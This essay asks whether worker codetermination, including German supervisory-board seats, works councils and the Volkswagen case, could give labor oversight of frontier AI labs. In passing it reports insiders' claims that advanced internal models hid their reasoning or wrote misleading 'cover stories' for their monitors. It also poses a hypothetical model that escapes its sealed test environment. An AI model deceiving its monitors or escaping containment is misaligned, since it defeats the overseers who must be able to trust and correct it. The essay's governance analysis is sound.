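# Could worker codetermination give labor real oversight of frontier AI development?

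## What codetermination is and what overseeing an AI lab would require

Codetermination is the legal right of employees to take part in decisions about how their company is run. In Germany, which has the best-known version, employees of large companies elect some of the people who supervise management, and employees of almost any workplace may elect a council that deals with the employer on daily matters. Austria, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries have their own versions. American law has mostly left such decisions to owners and the managers they appoint.

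These rights grew out of labor conflict. *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, a review by the American think tank Economic Policy Institute, traces them to periods when unions were already strong. The unions mostly wanted them to supplement bargaining over pay and conditions, and often got less than they asked for.

Whether such rights could work at a frontier AI lab is a newer question. Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Workers elsewhere have mostly used codetermination to protect jobs, hours and conditions, but the decisions that worry people about AI labs are whether to train a more capable model, who may use it and when to stop. Overseeing a lab means finding out about such a decision while it is still open and being able to change it.

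### Board seats, works councils and collective bargaining

Board-level representation gives workers seats on the body that directs a company or supervises its managers. In Germany that body is a separate supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss executives. Nearly all European laws of this kind give workers a minority of the seats, usually 20 or 33 percent. In the largest German companies workers hold up to half the seats, but shareholders keep a tie-breaking vote, as Jäger and Schoefer explain in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026).

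A works council is a body elected by all the employees of a workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. It has statutory rights against the employer on matters such as shifts, leave and dismissals. About 40 percent of German workers have one. Germany's Works Constitution Act bars councils and employers from taking industrial action against each other, so a works council may not call a strike. In the Nordic countries, union representatives in the workplace often do the work of both a union and a works council.

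Collective bargaining is negotiation between employers and unions that ends in a binding contract. The International Labour Organisation's *Convention (No. 154) concerning the promotion of collective bargaining* (1981) extends the term to talks about working conditions, terms of employment and relations between the two sides. Strictly speaking, this is not codetermination, since the rights come from a contract and last only as long as it does. But a strong union can strike, and it can win terms that no statute provides, including a technology agreement, which sets rules for introducing new technology in the workplace. By Jäger and Schoefer's figures, collective agreements covered about 52 percent of German workers in 2020, against roughly 6 percent in the American private sector, where OpenAI and Anthropic hire most of their staff.

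### From information to consent

Scholars of industrial relations have long sorted these arrangements by how much say they give workers. *Mapping employee involvement and participation in institutional context* (Dundon, Wilkinson and Ackers, 2022) describes an "escalator" of participation that Mick Marchington and colleagues drew in 1992 after studying 25 British organisations. The same research found that schemes with the same name could be a gimmick in one company and serious and well funded in another. Three levels of participation are enough here, each with an everyday German example.

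An information right obliges the employer to tell workers' representatives about a plan or a fact, but gives them no say over the outcome. For example, a company about to hire a senior executive only has to notify the works council in good time. The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002), which sets minimum rights across the bloc, defines information as data that lets the representatives examine the subject, so a bare announcement should not be enough.

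A consultation right requires the employer to hear the workers' side before making a decision, but leaves the decision to the employer. If a company wants to dismiss a bookkeeper, for example, it must first give the works council its reasons, or the notice is void. The council then has a week to object in writing, for instance because the bookkeeper could do another job in the company. The company may still dismiss the bookkeeper, but it must attach the objection to the notice. If the council has objected and the bookkeeper goes to court, the company must usually keep them on until the court rules.

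A consent right, or veto, stops the employer from acting until the workers' side agrees or an arbiter rules. For example, an employer cannot set the holiday schedule, or the start and end of the working day, without the works council's agreement. If the two sides disagree, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, who vote first without the independent chair. If they tie, they talk again and then vote with the chair. The result binds both sides. Even this strongest right is therefore rarely an absolute veto, because the chair can cast the deciding vote after the council refuses. That seems sensible enough for a holiday schedule, but a decision to release an AI model would depend heavily on who the chair was and what they knew about AI.

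EPI found that most countries with laws on workplace representatives give them consultation rights at most. Board seats are hard to place on the ladder because a worker director's vote looks like a right of consent, but a minority can lose every vote. In practice, a seat is closer to a consultation right with unusually good access to information, since worker directors read the board papers.

### The decisions that matter at a lab

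OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safety work into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Oversight would have to cover at least six decisions across those stages.

1. Starting a training run, or carrying on with one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the method in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.
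2. Internal deployment, meaning a lab's use of its own models inside the company, often before any public release.
3. Public release. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, if given suitable tools and access, discover new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no human directing it along the way. The company said this called for stronger safeguards.
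4. The choice of customers. A hospital and an army may want the same model.
5. Spending on safety, in people and computing power as well as money. OpenAI's new monitoring carries a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Staffing can be just as contentious: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up its team for catastrophic risks in July, which OpenAI disputes.
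6. Stopping. OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments behind its tighter safeguards: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence about Astra's abilities.

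Internal deployment is the hardest of these for outsiders to see. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run models internally with fewer safeguards, including versions that comply with any request. An internal model may also have permission to change code, launch training runs or call on other models. Regulators can learn about a public product from user reports, press coverage and outside research, but they have no such independent sources for an internal one. California's law on frontier AI does cover internal use, but under it companies submit confidential risk summaries and keep the underlying test data. This is probably the best opening argument for a worker role, because some of the lab's employees already use these systems every day.

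*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that a team of technical and governance staff report on each internal deployment to a separate board, which would have the final say. That board could consist of independent outside experts. An elected committee of employees could fill the same role instead.

Most rights on the ladder begin when the employer proposes a change, and continuing a training run is not a change. Representatives would therefore need a right to raise the question of stopping themselves. German works councils have a modest version of this right. They may propose ways to protect jobs, including proposals about production and investment, and the employer must discuss them. In a workplace with more than 100 employees, an employer who thinks the proposals inadequate must explain why in writing. But this is still only a right to consultation, and it concerns employment.

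### Three groups called labor

People who call for labor to have a voice in AI can mean any of three groups of workers. The first is the labs' own employees, from researchers and engineers to recruiters and lawyers. The second is contractors who serve the labs, for example by rating model outputs or cleaning the offices, often on another company's payroll. The third, and by far the largest, is workers elsewhere whose jobs AI changes, such as call center agents, translators and programmers at other firms.

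A right for one group does not extend to the others, mainly because labor law attaches rights to an employment relationship. The EU directive lets each country define "employee", so a contractor's position depends on national law and on who signed the contract. German employers must tell the works council where people without an employment contract will work, for how long, and on what tasks. The council therefore has information about contractors, but their concerns are not its main business.

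Workers outside the lab have even less influence over it. A call center's works council may have considerable say when its employer introduces an AI system, but it has no rights against the lab that trained the model. A representative elected by lab engineers has no duty to call center agents, and the two groups' interests may conflict, since the product that funds the engineers' pay may replace the agents. A milder conflict can arise in ordinary companies. EPI notes that strong workplace representation may raise job security at the expense of people who do not yet work there.

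None of the three groups covers the whole public, either. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the people left without electricity will never have worked for a lab or lost a job to AI. Worker representatives might protect these people, but labor law would not normally give representatives that task.

### Five tests for a right

A right can look strong on paper but give workers no oversight. Five tests help show whether a right provides oversight: reach, information, timing, power to stop and motive.

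Reach is whether the workers' right covers the decision at all. The EU directive requires consultation on threats to employment and on substantial changes in how people work, but only information on the general development of the company's activities. Releasing a dangerous model might not change any employee's job or hours, so under these minimum rules staff could expect, at most, to be told about it. In the US, EPI cites a 1981 Supreme Court ruling that narrowed the subjects unions may bargain over, on the ground that employers need "unencumbered decision-making".

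To pass the information test, representatives must both learn the facts and understand them. Confidentiality makes the facts harder to learn. Under the directive, an employer may withhold information whose disclosure would seriously harm the business, subject to review by a court or public authority, and a lab could claim such harm for almost anything about an unreleased model. Representatives generally may not share what they receive in confidence with the people who elected them. For European Works Councils, which represent staff of companies that operate in several EU countries, revised rules now require management to justify such secrecy, according to kliemt.blog (2025), an employment-law site. Lab researchers are clearly better able than most workforces to understand the facts, but sometimes management does not have the facts either. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear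 unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites insiders who say the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" versions for their monitors.

Timing concerns whether worker representatives get the facts before management decides. One Finnish representative in EPI's review complained that management had "already decided the course of action" by the time the representative heard of it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025), the source of those revised rules, requires management to give a reasoned written response to the council's opinion before it decides. That works best when there is a clear moment of decision, but a lab may adjust an internal model continuously, with no launch date around which to schedule consultation.

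The power to stop includes the power to delay, since a few weeks can matter to a company racing its competitors. Board seats have a discouraging record on this. One French worker director in EPI's review, first elected in 1999, had never managed to overturn a vote. Even a consent right depends on the penalty for ignoring it. If a German employer hires someone without the works council's consent and then defies a court order to reverse the hiring, the maximum fine is 250 euros a day, which would be too little to deter a frontier lab.

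Motive is whether the representatives would want to use their power. Many worker directors defer to management on strategy, some because they expect to lose and others because they think a profitable company is good for its workers. One Austrian representative considered running the company to be management's job and did not interfere. Lab employees could be different, since Mills found staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. But employees who own shares in a lab stand to gain from the products they would be judging.

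### A disputed release

Suppose a lab agrees with its staff not to release any new model to the public until an elected committee consents or an arbiter rules. Eight weeks before a planned release, the committee gets the full test results and hires a specialist to review them. In several trials, the model broke out of its sealed test environment, and the engineers' fix works only most of the time. Management still wants to release the model.

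A committee can have a right that covers the decision, get the facts early, and have the power to refuse, yet still vote yes. A rival may be about to launch a similar model, the members may own shares, and the colleagues who elected them may have spent two years on this one. The right then meets the tests of coverage, information, timing and power, but the members have too little motive to refuse.

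A yes vote can still be real oversight if the members studied the results and honestly concluded that the fix was good enough. If they would have voted yes whatever the results, they lack the motive to oversee the lab. An outsider who sees only the vote will struggle to tell which is the case, and the committee's approval could even make the release harder to criticize.

If the story changed slightly, oversight would fail at a different point. If the committee had only a consultation right, management could read its objections, reply with reasons and release the model on schedule. If the committee could refuse and the arbiter agreed, the lab might keep the model for its own use. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated that policy for future models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model could go on writing code and running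 experiments inside the company, and an agreement that covered only public release would give the committee no say in that.

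## Worker seats on German supervisory boards

Three German laws give workers seats on supervisory boards. The number of seats depends on the size of the company and, under one of the laws, on its industry.

### A third, a half and full parity

Companies with more than 500 employees must reserve a third of the supervisory board for workers, who elect their members by secret ballot. The rule dates from 1952, and its current version is the One-Third Participation Act, *Gesetz über die Drittelbeteiligung der Arbeitnehmer im Aufsichtsrat* (2004). Unions had campaigned for half the seats in every large company, and EPI reports that they saw getting only a third as a defeat.

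The Codetermination Act, *Gesetz über die Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer* (1976), gives workers half the supervisory board seats in companies with more than 2,000 employees. The board grows with the workforce, from 12 members to 16, and to 20 above 20,000 employees. On a board of 20, the workers' seats go to seven employees, one of them an executive, and three union representatives. The union seats could be useful for oversight, since a union official's salary does not depend on the company. The shareholders' tie-breaking vote was a concession to the Free Democrats, the business-friendly partner in the governing coalition, but employers' associations still fought the law. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1979 that the division of seats was constitutional, according to a note in the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Act Concerning Co-determination of Employees*, a partial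 English translation.

Coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees have full parity, so shareholders have no tie-breaking vote. The iron and steel industry introduced parity in 1947. In the winter of 1950–51, the metalworkers' and miners' unions held strike ballots over parity, and hundreds of thousands of workers said they were ready to strike, as Route Solidarität's *Wer für sein Menschenrecht und seine Freiheit kämpfen will* (2026) recounts. That spring, parliament passed the parity law, *Gesetz über die Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer in den Aufsichtsräten und Vorständen* (1951).

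A standard board under the 1951 law has 11 members. Shareholders and workers have five each, and the eleventh is a neutral member who needs the support of at least three people from each side. The neutral member may not work for the company, hold a post in a union or employers' association, or have a significant financial stake in the business. If the two sides cannot agree, a mediation committee with two members from each side proposes three candidates, and the shareholders' meeting picks one. The shareholders may reject all three for serious reasons, but a court can review the rejection. If the court upholds the rejection of a second list as well, the shareholders choose alone. Shareholders therefore have the final say on the neutral member even under full parity, though only after a long procedure.

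The 1951 law also requires each company to have a labor director, who is a full member of the management board. The supervisory board cannot appoint or dismiss the labor director against the votes of a majority of its worker members, which gives those members something close to a veto. The 1976 law requires a labor director too, but without this veto.

| Company | Workers' share of seats | If the two sides disagree |
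|---|---|---|
| More than 500 employees (2004 law) | One third | Shareholders outvote workers |
| More than 2,000 employees (1976 law) | Half | The chair, usually from the shareholders' side, votes twice |
| Coal and steel, more than 1,000 employees (1951 law) | Half of the seats other than the neutral one | The neutral member decides |

The 1976 and 2004 laws exempt companies of any size that directly and mainly pursue scientific, educational, charitable or political aims, as well as the news media. An AI lab might try to claim the scientific exemption, but one that sells subscriptions to millions of people would probably struggle to show that science was its main purpose.

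Other companies avoid the laws through their legal form. Sick (2026), in *Mitbestimmung zukünftig sichern*, mainly blames the European Company, a form under EU law in which management negotiates worker participation with the staff. A firm that converts before it reaches a German threshold can generally keep its old arrangement as it grows, even if that arrangement includes no worker seats. Sick writes for the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the unions. A growing share of large German companies escape the 1976 law, according to new figures from the foundation's institute reported by FinanzNachrichten.de in *Bericht* (2026). Göres (2026) also describes the law's loopholes in *50 Jahre Mitbestimmungsgesetz*, an article in the newspaper taz for the law's fiftieth anniversary.

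Economists had found little sign that firms avoided worker representation. In Finland, for example, firms did not hold their headcount just below the threshold for it, and German companies did not delay incorporation to escape it. But neither test would detect firms changing their legal form, so both sets of findings can be right.

### A vote that ties ten to ten

Suppose a German AI lab has 25,000 employees and a 20-seat supervisory board, and its internal rules require the board's consent for each major model release. The managers want to release a new model. All ten worker members oppose the release, and all ten shareholder members support it.

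It matters a lot who chairs the meeting. The board elects its chair by two thirds of all members, which here means 14 votes. If no candidate gets 14, the shareholder members alone choose the chair in a second ballot, and the worker members choose the deputy. The shareholders' side can therefore always secure the chair.

The first vote on the release ends 10 to 10, so the motion fails for the moment because it needs a majority of the votes cast. The board then votes again on the same question. If that vote also ties, the chair has two votes, and the release passes 11 to 10. An absent chair can send the extra vote in writing, but the deputy never gets one. The 1976 law sets no waiting period between the two rounds of voting, so the workers' opposition might delay the release by only a few minutes.

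The chair's extra vote helps the shareholders' side only if its members vote together. If one shareholder member found the safety tests alarming and joined the workers, the board would reject the release 11 to 9 on the first vote, leaving no tie for the chair to break. On a nine-seat board with three worker members, the workers would have to persuade two people. Parity therefore gives workers more influence than the casting vote suggests, if someone on the other side is open to persuasion. The workers' side can also split, because its executive member may vote with management.

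Appointing a manager takes longer. A candidate first needs 14 of the 20 votes. If that fails, a committee of four, with two members from each side, has a month to propose a name, and the candidate then needs 11 votes. If that also fails, the board votes again and the chair has two votes. The same steps apply to dismissals. Worker members can therefore delay the choice of a new chief executive for some weeks but cannot prevent it.

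### What the board controls

Only the supervisory board can appoint or dismiss the people who run the company, and it needs good cause to dismiss them. The bylaws cannot give this power to the shareholders' meeting. At an AI lab, the choice of chief executive could affect safety more than any single vote on releasing a model.

The board also has strong rights to information. Managers must report on planned business policy at least once a year and on sales and the general course of business at least once a quarter. They must report major transactions early enough, where possible, for the board to comment first. Any one member may also demand a report on the company's affairs, which goes to the whole board, normally in writing. A worker member who heard that a model had escaped its test environment could use this right to get an account of what happened.

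But the member would have to know what to ask. The routine reports cover plans, profits, sales and transactions large enough to affect the company's finances. Managers must also tell the chair about other important events and run a system that detects threats to the company's survival. A model that could help someone attack a hospital does not necessarily threaten the company that sells it. A board seat therefore does better on the information test when someone on the staff has already raised the alarm.

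The board cannot run the business or give the managers daily orders. Its main control over individual decisions is its power to withhold consent from certain transactions. The bylaws or the board must specify which transactions need consent, and these often include large acquisitions and loans. A company could add frontier training runs or model releases. But if the workers' side proposed this and the shareholders' side objected, the chair's second vote would settle that too.

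A refusal is also not final, because the managers can take the matter to the shareholders' meeting, which can override the board with three quarters of the votes cast. In the example above, the workers and their one ally might block the release and lose to the shareholders a few weeks later. The delay could still be valuable, since the managers would have to argue their case again before a larger audience.

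### Secrecy toward the staff

Worker and shareholder members of the supervisory board have the same duty to keep confidential reports, confidential discussions and company secrets to themselves. A member who breaks this duty may have to compensate the company for the damage, and in a dispute the member must prove that they took proper care. Revealing a company secret can also be a crime.

If the worker member at the lab received the report on the model's escape, the member could not show it to the safety researchers who voted for them, even though one of those researchers might be best able to judge its accuracy. The member also could not warn the rest of the staff. At the next election, the voters would not know whether their representative had questioned the managers closely or accepted the report without question.

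The voters cannot decide in advance how a board member will vote either. Under the 1951 law, for instance, board members are not bound by instructions. This helps a member who wants to follow the evidence, but staff who elect a critic of fast releases cannot make that person vote against a fast release.

Some secrecy is justified, particularly at a lab, where a leaked report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. Worker members also find legitimate uses for what they learn. An Austrian board member who was also the chief union negotiator told interviewers that knowing the company's finances was a great help in wage talks, according to EPI. Someone who holds both posts can use the information without passing a document to anyone. But many other representatives in the same interviews had little or no contact with the union or with shop-floor representatives.

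### The 1994 reform

A research overview in the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmung* reports that companies with worker directors often score better on important measures. This finding warrants caution because German law requires worker directors only at larger companies, which differ from smaller ones in many other ways. Comparing companies that have worker directors with those that don't is therefore a poor way to measure the directors' effect.

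A 1994 change in the law offered a better comparison. Until then, even small German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the board seats, unless they were family companies. The reform dropped this requirement for corporations registered on or after August 10, 1994, as long as they stayed below 500 employees. Older corporations had to keep the worker seats. Two similar companies founded a few months apart could therefore have different boards for as long as they existed.

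Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared the two groups using German social security records. Older companies might differ from younger ones for reasons unrelated to their boards, so the economists also compared older and younger limited liability companies, whose rules did not change. If the older limited liability companies paid 1 percent more than the younger ones, for example, a 1 percent gap among stock corporations would not be evidence that worker directors affected pay. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the gap among limited liability companies from the gap among stock corporations.

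Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. Jäger and Schoefer, summarizing the study, write that it rules out a wage effect of more than about 4 percent, whereas economists typically put the US union wage premium at 10 to 20 percent. The study also found no effect on pay inequality within companies or on labor's share of revenue.

The German companies with worker directors had, if anything, slightly more capital per worker than those without. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted that codetermination would leave companies short of capital. They argued that once investors have paid for a new factory, workers on the board can demand a larger share of what it earns, so investors who foresee this do not build it. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The full study, *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), also found that companies with worker directors outsourced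 less work and employed somewhat more skilled staff.

This study provides probably the most convincing evidence on worker directors in Germany, but it concerns the weakest form of the right, in which workers hold a third of the board seats. The companies were also young, and those without worker seats had to be fairly small. The study cannot show what effect ten worker members have on a board of 20, and still less what effect full parity has in a steel company.

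### Finland, Norway and the cross-country evidence

In 1991 Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Jäger, Schoefer and Jarkko Harju compared firms that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with firms that had 50 to 149. Wages rose in both groups between 1988 and 1997, but after 1991 the premium over the average worker's pay shrank in both. By 1997, the larger firms still paid about 2 percent more than average, while the smaller firms no longer paid a premium. Productivity, investment and survival also tended to improve a little in the covered firms.

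The Finnish right is looser than the German one. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) reports that workers took up formal board-level representation in only about 15 percent of covered firms and negotiated some other arrangement in another 40 percent. The study therefore measures the effect of having the right to claim a voice, which often meant better information and regular discussion instead of a vote.

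In 1973, Norwegian workers gained a right to board seats in firms with 30 or more employees. Christine Blandhol and three colleagues compared firms just above and just below a size threshold, and also followed individual firms as workers joined their boards. Firms with worker directors paid more, but mainly because they were larger and more unionized, and the seats added little or nothing to pay. A weakness of the threshold comparison is that it assumes firms do not adjust their size to avoid the law.

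All these studies compare individual firms, so they might miss some effects of a national law. For example, if companies without worker directors also had to improve conditions to compete for staff, a comparison between the two groups would show no difference. Jäger and colleagues therefore compared whole countries, using 10 major reforms across 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. They compared each reforming country with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the reform. They found no significant effect on wage growth, labor's share of income, productivity growth or economic growth. Strikes did not clearly change either, though union membership may have risen.

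The country-level estimates are imprecise because there were so few reforms, and governments may have passed the laws when the economy was changing anyway. The firm-level estimates are also somewhat uncertain. In the journal version of the review, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) describe the effects as zero or small but do not rule out moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability.

### Why the effects are small

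Jäger and colleagues offer three explanations. The laws may give workers too little authority to change much. European companies may already consult workers informally so much that a formal right adds little. Unions, collective agreements and labor regulation may already provide most of what worker directors could win.

If worker seats have had little effect mainly because they carry too little authority, a minority of seats will probably be as weak at an AI lab as elsewhere. If the main reason is European habits and institutions, the same seats could have larger effects in an American company, for better or worse.

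Some evidence counts against the explanations based on European conditions. France introduced worker directors in large firms in 2015, and a 2025 study of that reform found results similar to the German and Finnish ones, according to Jäger and Schoefer. Industrial relations are far more hostile in France, so if informal cooperation were hiding the effect of board seats elsewhere, the effect should have been more visible there. But France also has strong labor regulation, so it is only partly comparable to the US. Researchers have also found that codetermination does not have larger effects where collective agreements cover fewer workers.

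The explanation based on authority fits the voting rules and what worker directors report. Fewer than 5 percent of Finnish representatives say they influence decisions on strategy, production, outsourcing or investment. In Sweden, worker directors are almost silent when the board discusses strategy but very active on personnel and working conditions, where over 90 percent of directors credit them with a large impact. EPI's interviews show a similar pattern. Worker directors won subsidized commuter tickets and wider pension eligibility, but were often frustrated when they tried to influence layoffs.

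The decisive test would be to give workers more authority and see whether more changes. German coal and steel companies have had full parity for 75 years, but they are a small and unusual group, and there is little reliable evidence on what parity caused there. The case for the first explanation is therefore good but incomplete.

Supporters of worker directors can object that votes are a poor measure of influence because boards try to reach unanimous decisions. A Czech representative in EPI's interviews had seen no fundamental conflict with shareholders or managers in 11 years, and a German one said that both sides aim for unanimity. A chief executive who expects a plan to anger ten worker members may soften it before the meeting or never propose it. The minutes would then record agreement, with no sign that the workers had changed anything.

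This is a fair objection to studies that count votes, but the economists compared wages, investment and other results, which should change if workers have influence by any route. The objection is therefore weak on wages. It is stronger on outsourcing, because German companies with worker directors outsourced less even though those directors could not outvote the other directors. Worker directors seem to have some influence without a majority, at least where workers' own jobs are at stake.

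Unanimous votes may also have a less encouraging cause, since many worker directors defer on strategy. An outside observer can't tell from the vote whether they shaped the plan or simply gave way.

Managers seem comfortable with worker directors. EPI cites surveys in which 71 percent of German executives opposed repealing the laws that give workers board seats, and 61 percent of Swedish directors thought worker directors were good for their companies, while 9 percent thought they were harmful. Many valued the information workers brought. Managers might approve less if worker directors regularly blocked their plans.

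### Product risk

None of these studies measured whether worker directors make a company's products safer. Jäger and colleagues state that their review covers only the economic consequences of the laws. The studies they reviewed tracked outcomes such as wages, jobs, investment, productivity and company survival, not whether a board with workers on it learned of a dangerous defect sooner or postponed a launch.

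The closest research is on financial conduct. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's collection includes summaries headed, in translation, "Less accounting cosmetics thanks to codetermination" and "Less risk in takeovers". Such findings would be relevant to oversight because they concern things managers might prefer to hide or gamble on, although a company that reports its finances honestly can still sell a dangerous product.

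The gap exists partly because wages and investment appear in official records for thousands of companies, while board discussions are confidential and serious product failures are rare. A researcher could compare product recalls or safety fines at companies on either side of the August 1994 cutoff. This would still miss the most important successes, since a hazard that the board caught before launch leads to no recall.

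Worker directors could still affect safety even if they have little effect on wages. Shareholders pay for at least part of any pay rise, so their representatives have a reason to resist it. But a warning about a dangerous product may save shareholders from lawsuits, so they might welcome it from anyone. One French worker director told interviewers that shareholder representatives "live in their bubble" and were often surprised by basic facts about the company. An engineer on an AI lab's board could similarly tell the investors on it things they didn't know about the company, and those facts could matter more.

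However, worker members could have real influence if the board treats a model's safety as something on which staff have special knowledge, as Swedish boards do with working conditions. The record suggests that they would mostly defer if the board treats the release as a matter of strategy, with revenue and a rival's launch date at stake. A frontier release involves both safety and strategy, and the pressure to treat it as strategy would be strongest when the lab was behind its rivals.

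No studies measure how worker board seats affect product risk, so the best evidence comes from individual companies, above all Volkswagen. It sold millions of cars rigged to pass emissions tests while workers held half the seats on its supervisory board.

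## Volkswagen's worker directors and the emissions fraud

Worker directors have more power at Volkswagen than at almost any other German company. They hold half of the 20 seats on the supervisory board, as the 1976 law requires. Two more seats belong to Lower Saxony, the company's home state, as long as it holds at least 15 percent of the ordinary shares, according to Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2024*. The state wants to keep jobs in the region, so its two members often side with the workers. When they do, the vote is 12 to 8, and the chair has no tie to break. Volkswagen is therefore where board seats would be most likely to help expose a hidden danger.

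### The Volkswagen Act

The workers' position has an unusual history. The Nazis built Volkswagen's main factory in Wolfsburg partly with assets they had taken from trade unions, as Steitz and Waldersee recount in *Explainer-Volkswagen Law*. After the war the British authorities put the company in public hands. When it became a stock corporation in 1960, Germany passed the Volkswagen Act to protect it from outside influence.

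Two clauses of the Act matter most. The first requires more than four fifths of the votes for shareholder decisions that usually need three quarters, so Lower Saxony can block them with its 20 percent. The second requires two thirds of the supervisory board to approve any decision to build or move a plant. On a full board that means 14 votes, so seven opponents can stop it. Workers hold ten seats and could still block a new factory if three of their members defected. The Act does not mention closing a plant, but Steitz and Waldersee describe the second clause as a veto over any far-reaching plan that affects factories.

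The European Commission challenged the Act in court twice. It won the first case, according to the European Court of Justice's summary, *The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital* (2007). Germany amended the Act in 2009, and the court dismissed the second challenge in 2013, according to Volkswagen's *Disclosures Required Under Takeover Law*.

The clause on plants gives workers a consent right that worker directors at most German companies lack. But it covers only factories, so managers do not need 14 votes to change the software in an engine.

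### What the veto achieved

Workers have used their power mainly to protect jobs. In December 2024, after months of talks and warning strikes, Volkswagen and the unions agreed to cut up to 35,000 jobs in Germany, according to a timeline from Euronext (2026). Daniela Cavallo, the works council chair, said the agreement had "expressly ruled out plant closures and layoffs for operational reasons", as ARY News reported in *Volkswagen plans to cut costs by 20% by end 2028*. By June 2026, about 28,000 employees had agreed to leave voluntarily, according to ntv's *28.000 VW-Mitarbeiter stimmen freiwilligem Konzernaustritt zu* (2026).

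The cuts were harder on prospective workers. The company planned to reduce its apprenticeships from 1,400 to 600 a year, according to RTTNews' *Volkswagen On Track With Restructuring Plan; Says 20K Workers Accept Early Exit*. It is also hard to tell how much the board seats contributed to the settlement, since a union that can stop production might have won similar terms without them.

Worker representatives seem to have bargained over new technology more than they resisted it. Jungle World, a left-wing German weekly, quotes the newspaper Die Welt praising Volkswagen for spending years cutting staff and moving to electric cars without major conflict, unlike Daimler or Continental.

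The veto faced a harder test in 2026, when management proposed to close German plants and nearly double the job cuts to around 100,000. The supervisory board rejected the plan in July. Management then considered asking the shareholders to overrule the board, according to the Reuters article *Explainer-Can Volkswagen sidestep board opposition to push through its overhaul?* (2026).

Workers have no vote at a shareholders' meeting. The shareholders other than Lower Saxony hold 80 percent of the votes, enough for the usual three-quarters majority but just short of the Volkswagen Act's "more than four fifths". People familiar with the matter told Reuters that management might rely on the general three-quarters rule for overriding a supervisory board. That could have led to a long legal dispute. Lower Saxony's government warned the company against circumventing the Act, according to *Niedersachsen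 warnt VW vor Aushebeln der Mitbestimmung* (2026).

The two sides settled before it came to that. On September 3 the board unanimously approved a plan to cut another 50,000 jobs worldwide, on top of 50,000 already being cut, as Amann, Steitz and Dey reported in *Volkswagen flags 50,000 job cuts across group as board approves turnaround plan*. Plants in Emden, Zwickau, Hanover and Neckarsulm will run out of models in stages from 2031, though the company will look for other uses for them. Spinning off the passenger-car and components businesses, which management had considered earlier, was no longer under discussion. Cavallo had strongly criticized management's plan over the summer but now called it a necessity, according to ABC News' *Volkswagen board approves cutting 50,000 more jobs and ending production* (2026).

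The July refusal therefore won a two-month delay and probably some concessions, but most of the job cuts remained. The workers' side also gave up some of its future power. According to Volkswagen, under the deal the supervisory board will limit its approval rights to measures of major significance for the whole group. In October, the World Socialist Web Site's *VW management, IG Metall union and works council escalate attacks* (2026) reported that management had also terminated 10 of the company's 13 collective agreements. The site is hostile to both management and the union.

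If a committee refused a release, managers at an AI lab could respond in much the same way. They could look for another body to approve it, then ask to narrow the committee's veto as part of the compromise.

### Who knew about the software

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in 11 million diesel vehicles to cheat emissions tests (Neuhaus, 2017). Such software, known as a defeat device, detects when a car is in an official test and reduces its emissions until the test ends. On the road, the cars emitted more than 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxide, according to *VW Denies Reports Board Members Got Early Warning Of Scandal*.

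The fraud may have begun almost a decade earlier. Investors suing the company allege that it decided to use the device by 2007. The Landgericht Braunschweig, a regional court, referred that allegation to a higher court for a test case, without ruling on whether it was true.

How many senior people knew is also disputed. Volkswagen suggested that a small group of engineers was responsible, but Fortune (2016) describes a leaked warning that the authorities would probably check the company's cars for a defeat device. Martin Winterkorn, then the chief executive, reportedly told Jones Day, the law firm that investigated for the company, that he knew in May 2014 about excess emissions in the US. In 2017 he told a parliamentary committee that he learned of the cheating only shortly before it became public.

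The events of September 2015 are clearer. On September 3, Volkswagen admitted to American regulators that it had used the device. A manager informed Winterkorn by letter the next day, according to a German newspaper report relayed by Reuters (2016). *18. oder 19. September* (Niedersächsischer Landtag, 2017), a written answer from Lower Saxony's government to the state parliament, confirms that nobody informed the supervisory board. The story broke on September 18, so the board found out 15 days after the regulators.

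Stephan Weil, the state's premier and a member of the board, learned of the fraud from the television news on September 19. Winterkorn publicly admitted it the next day without calling Weil first, and called him only after Weil's office complained to the company on September 21. Olaf Lies, the state's other board member, said that until September 25 he had learned most of what he knew from the newspapers. The full board discussed the fraud in detail that day, according to Volkswagen's *Topics discussed by the Supervisory Board*.

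The state's answer describes what its own two members experienced, but the failure to inform the supervisory board affected the worker members too. The worker members could have had private sources, though the only published account of an earlier warning to them is disputed. In February 2017 a German newspaper reported that in March 2015 Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the supervisory board until that April, had raised possible cheating with members of its steering committee. Those members reportedly included two worker representatives, works council leader Bernd Osterloh and Berthold Huber, a former head of the metalworkers' union IG Metall.

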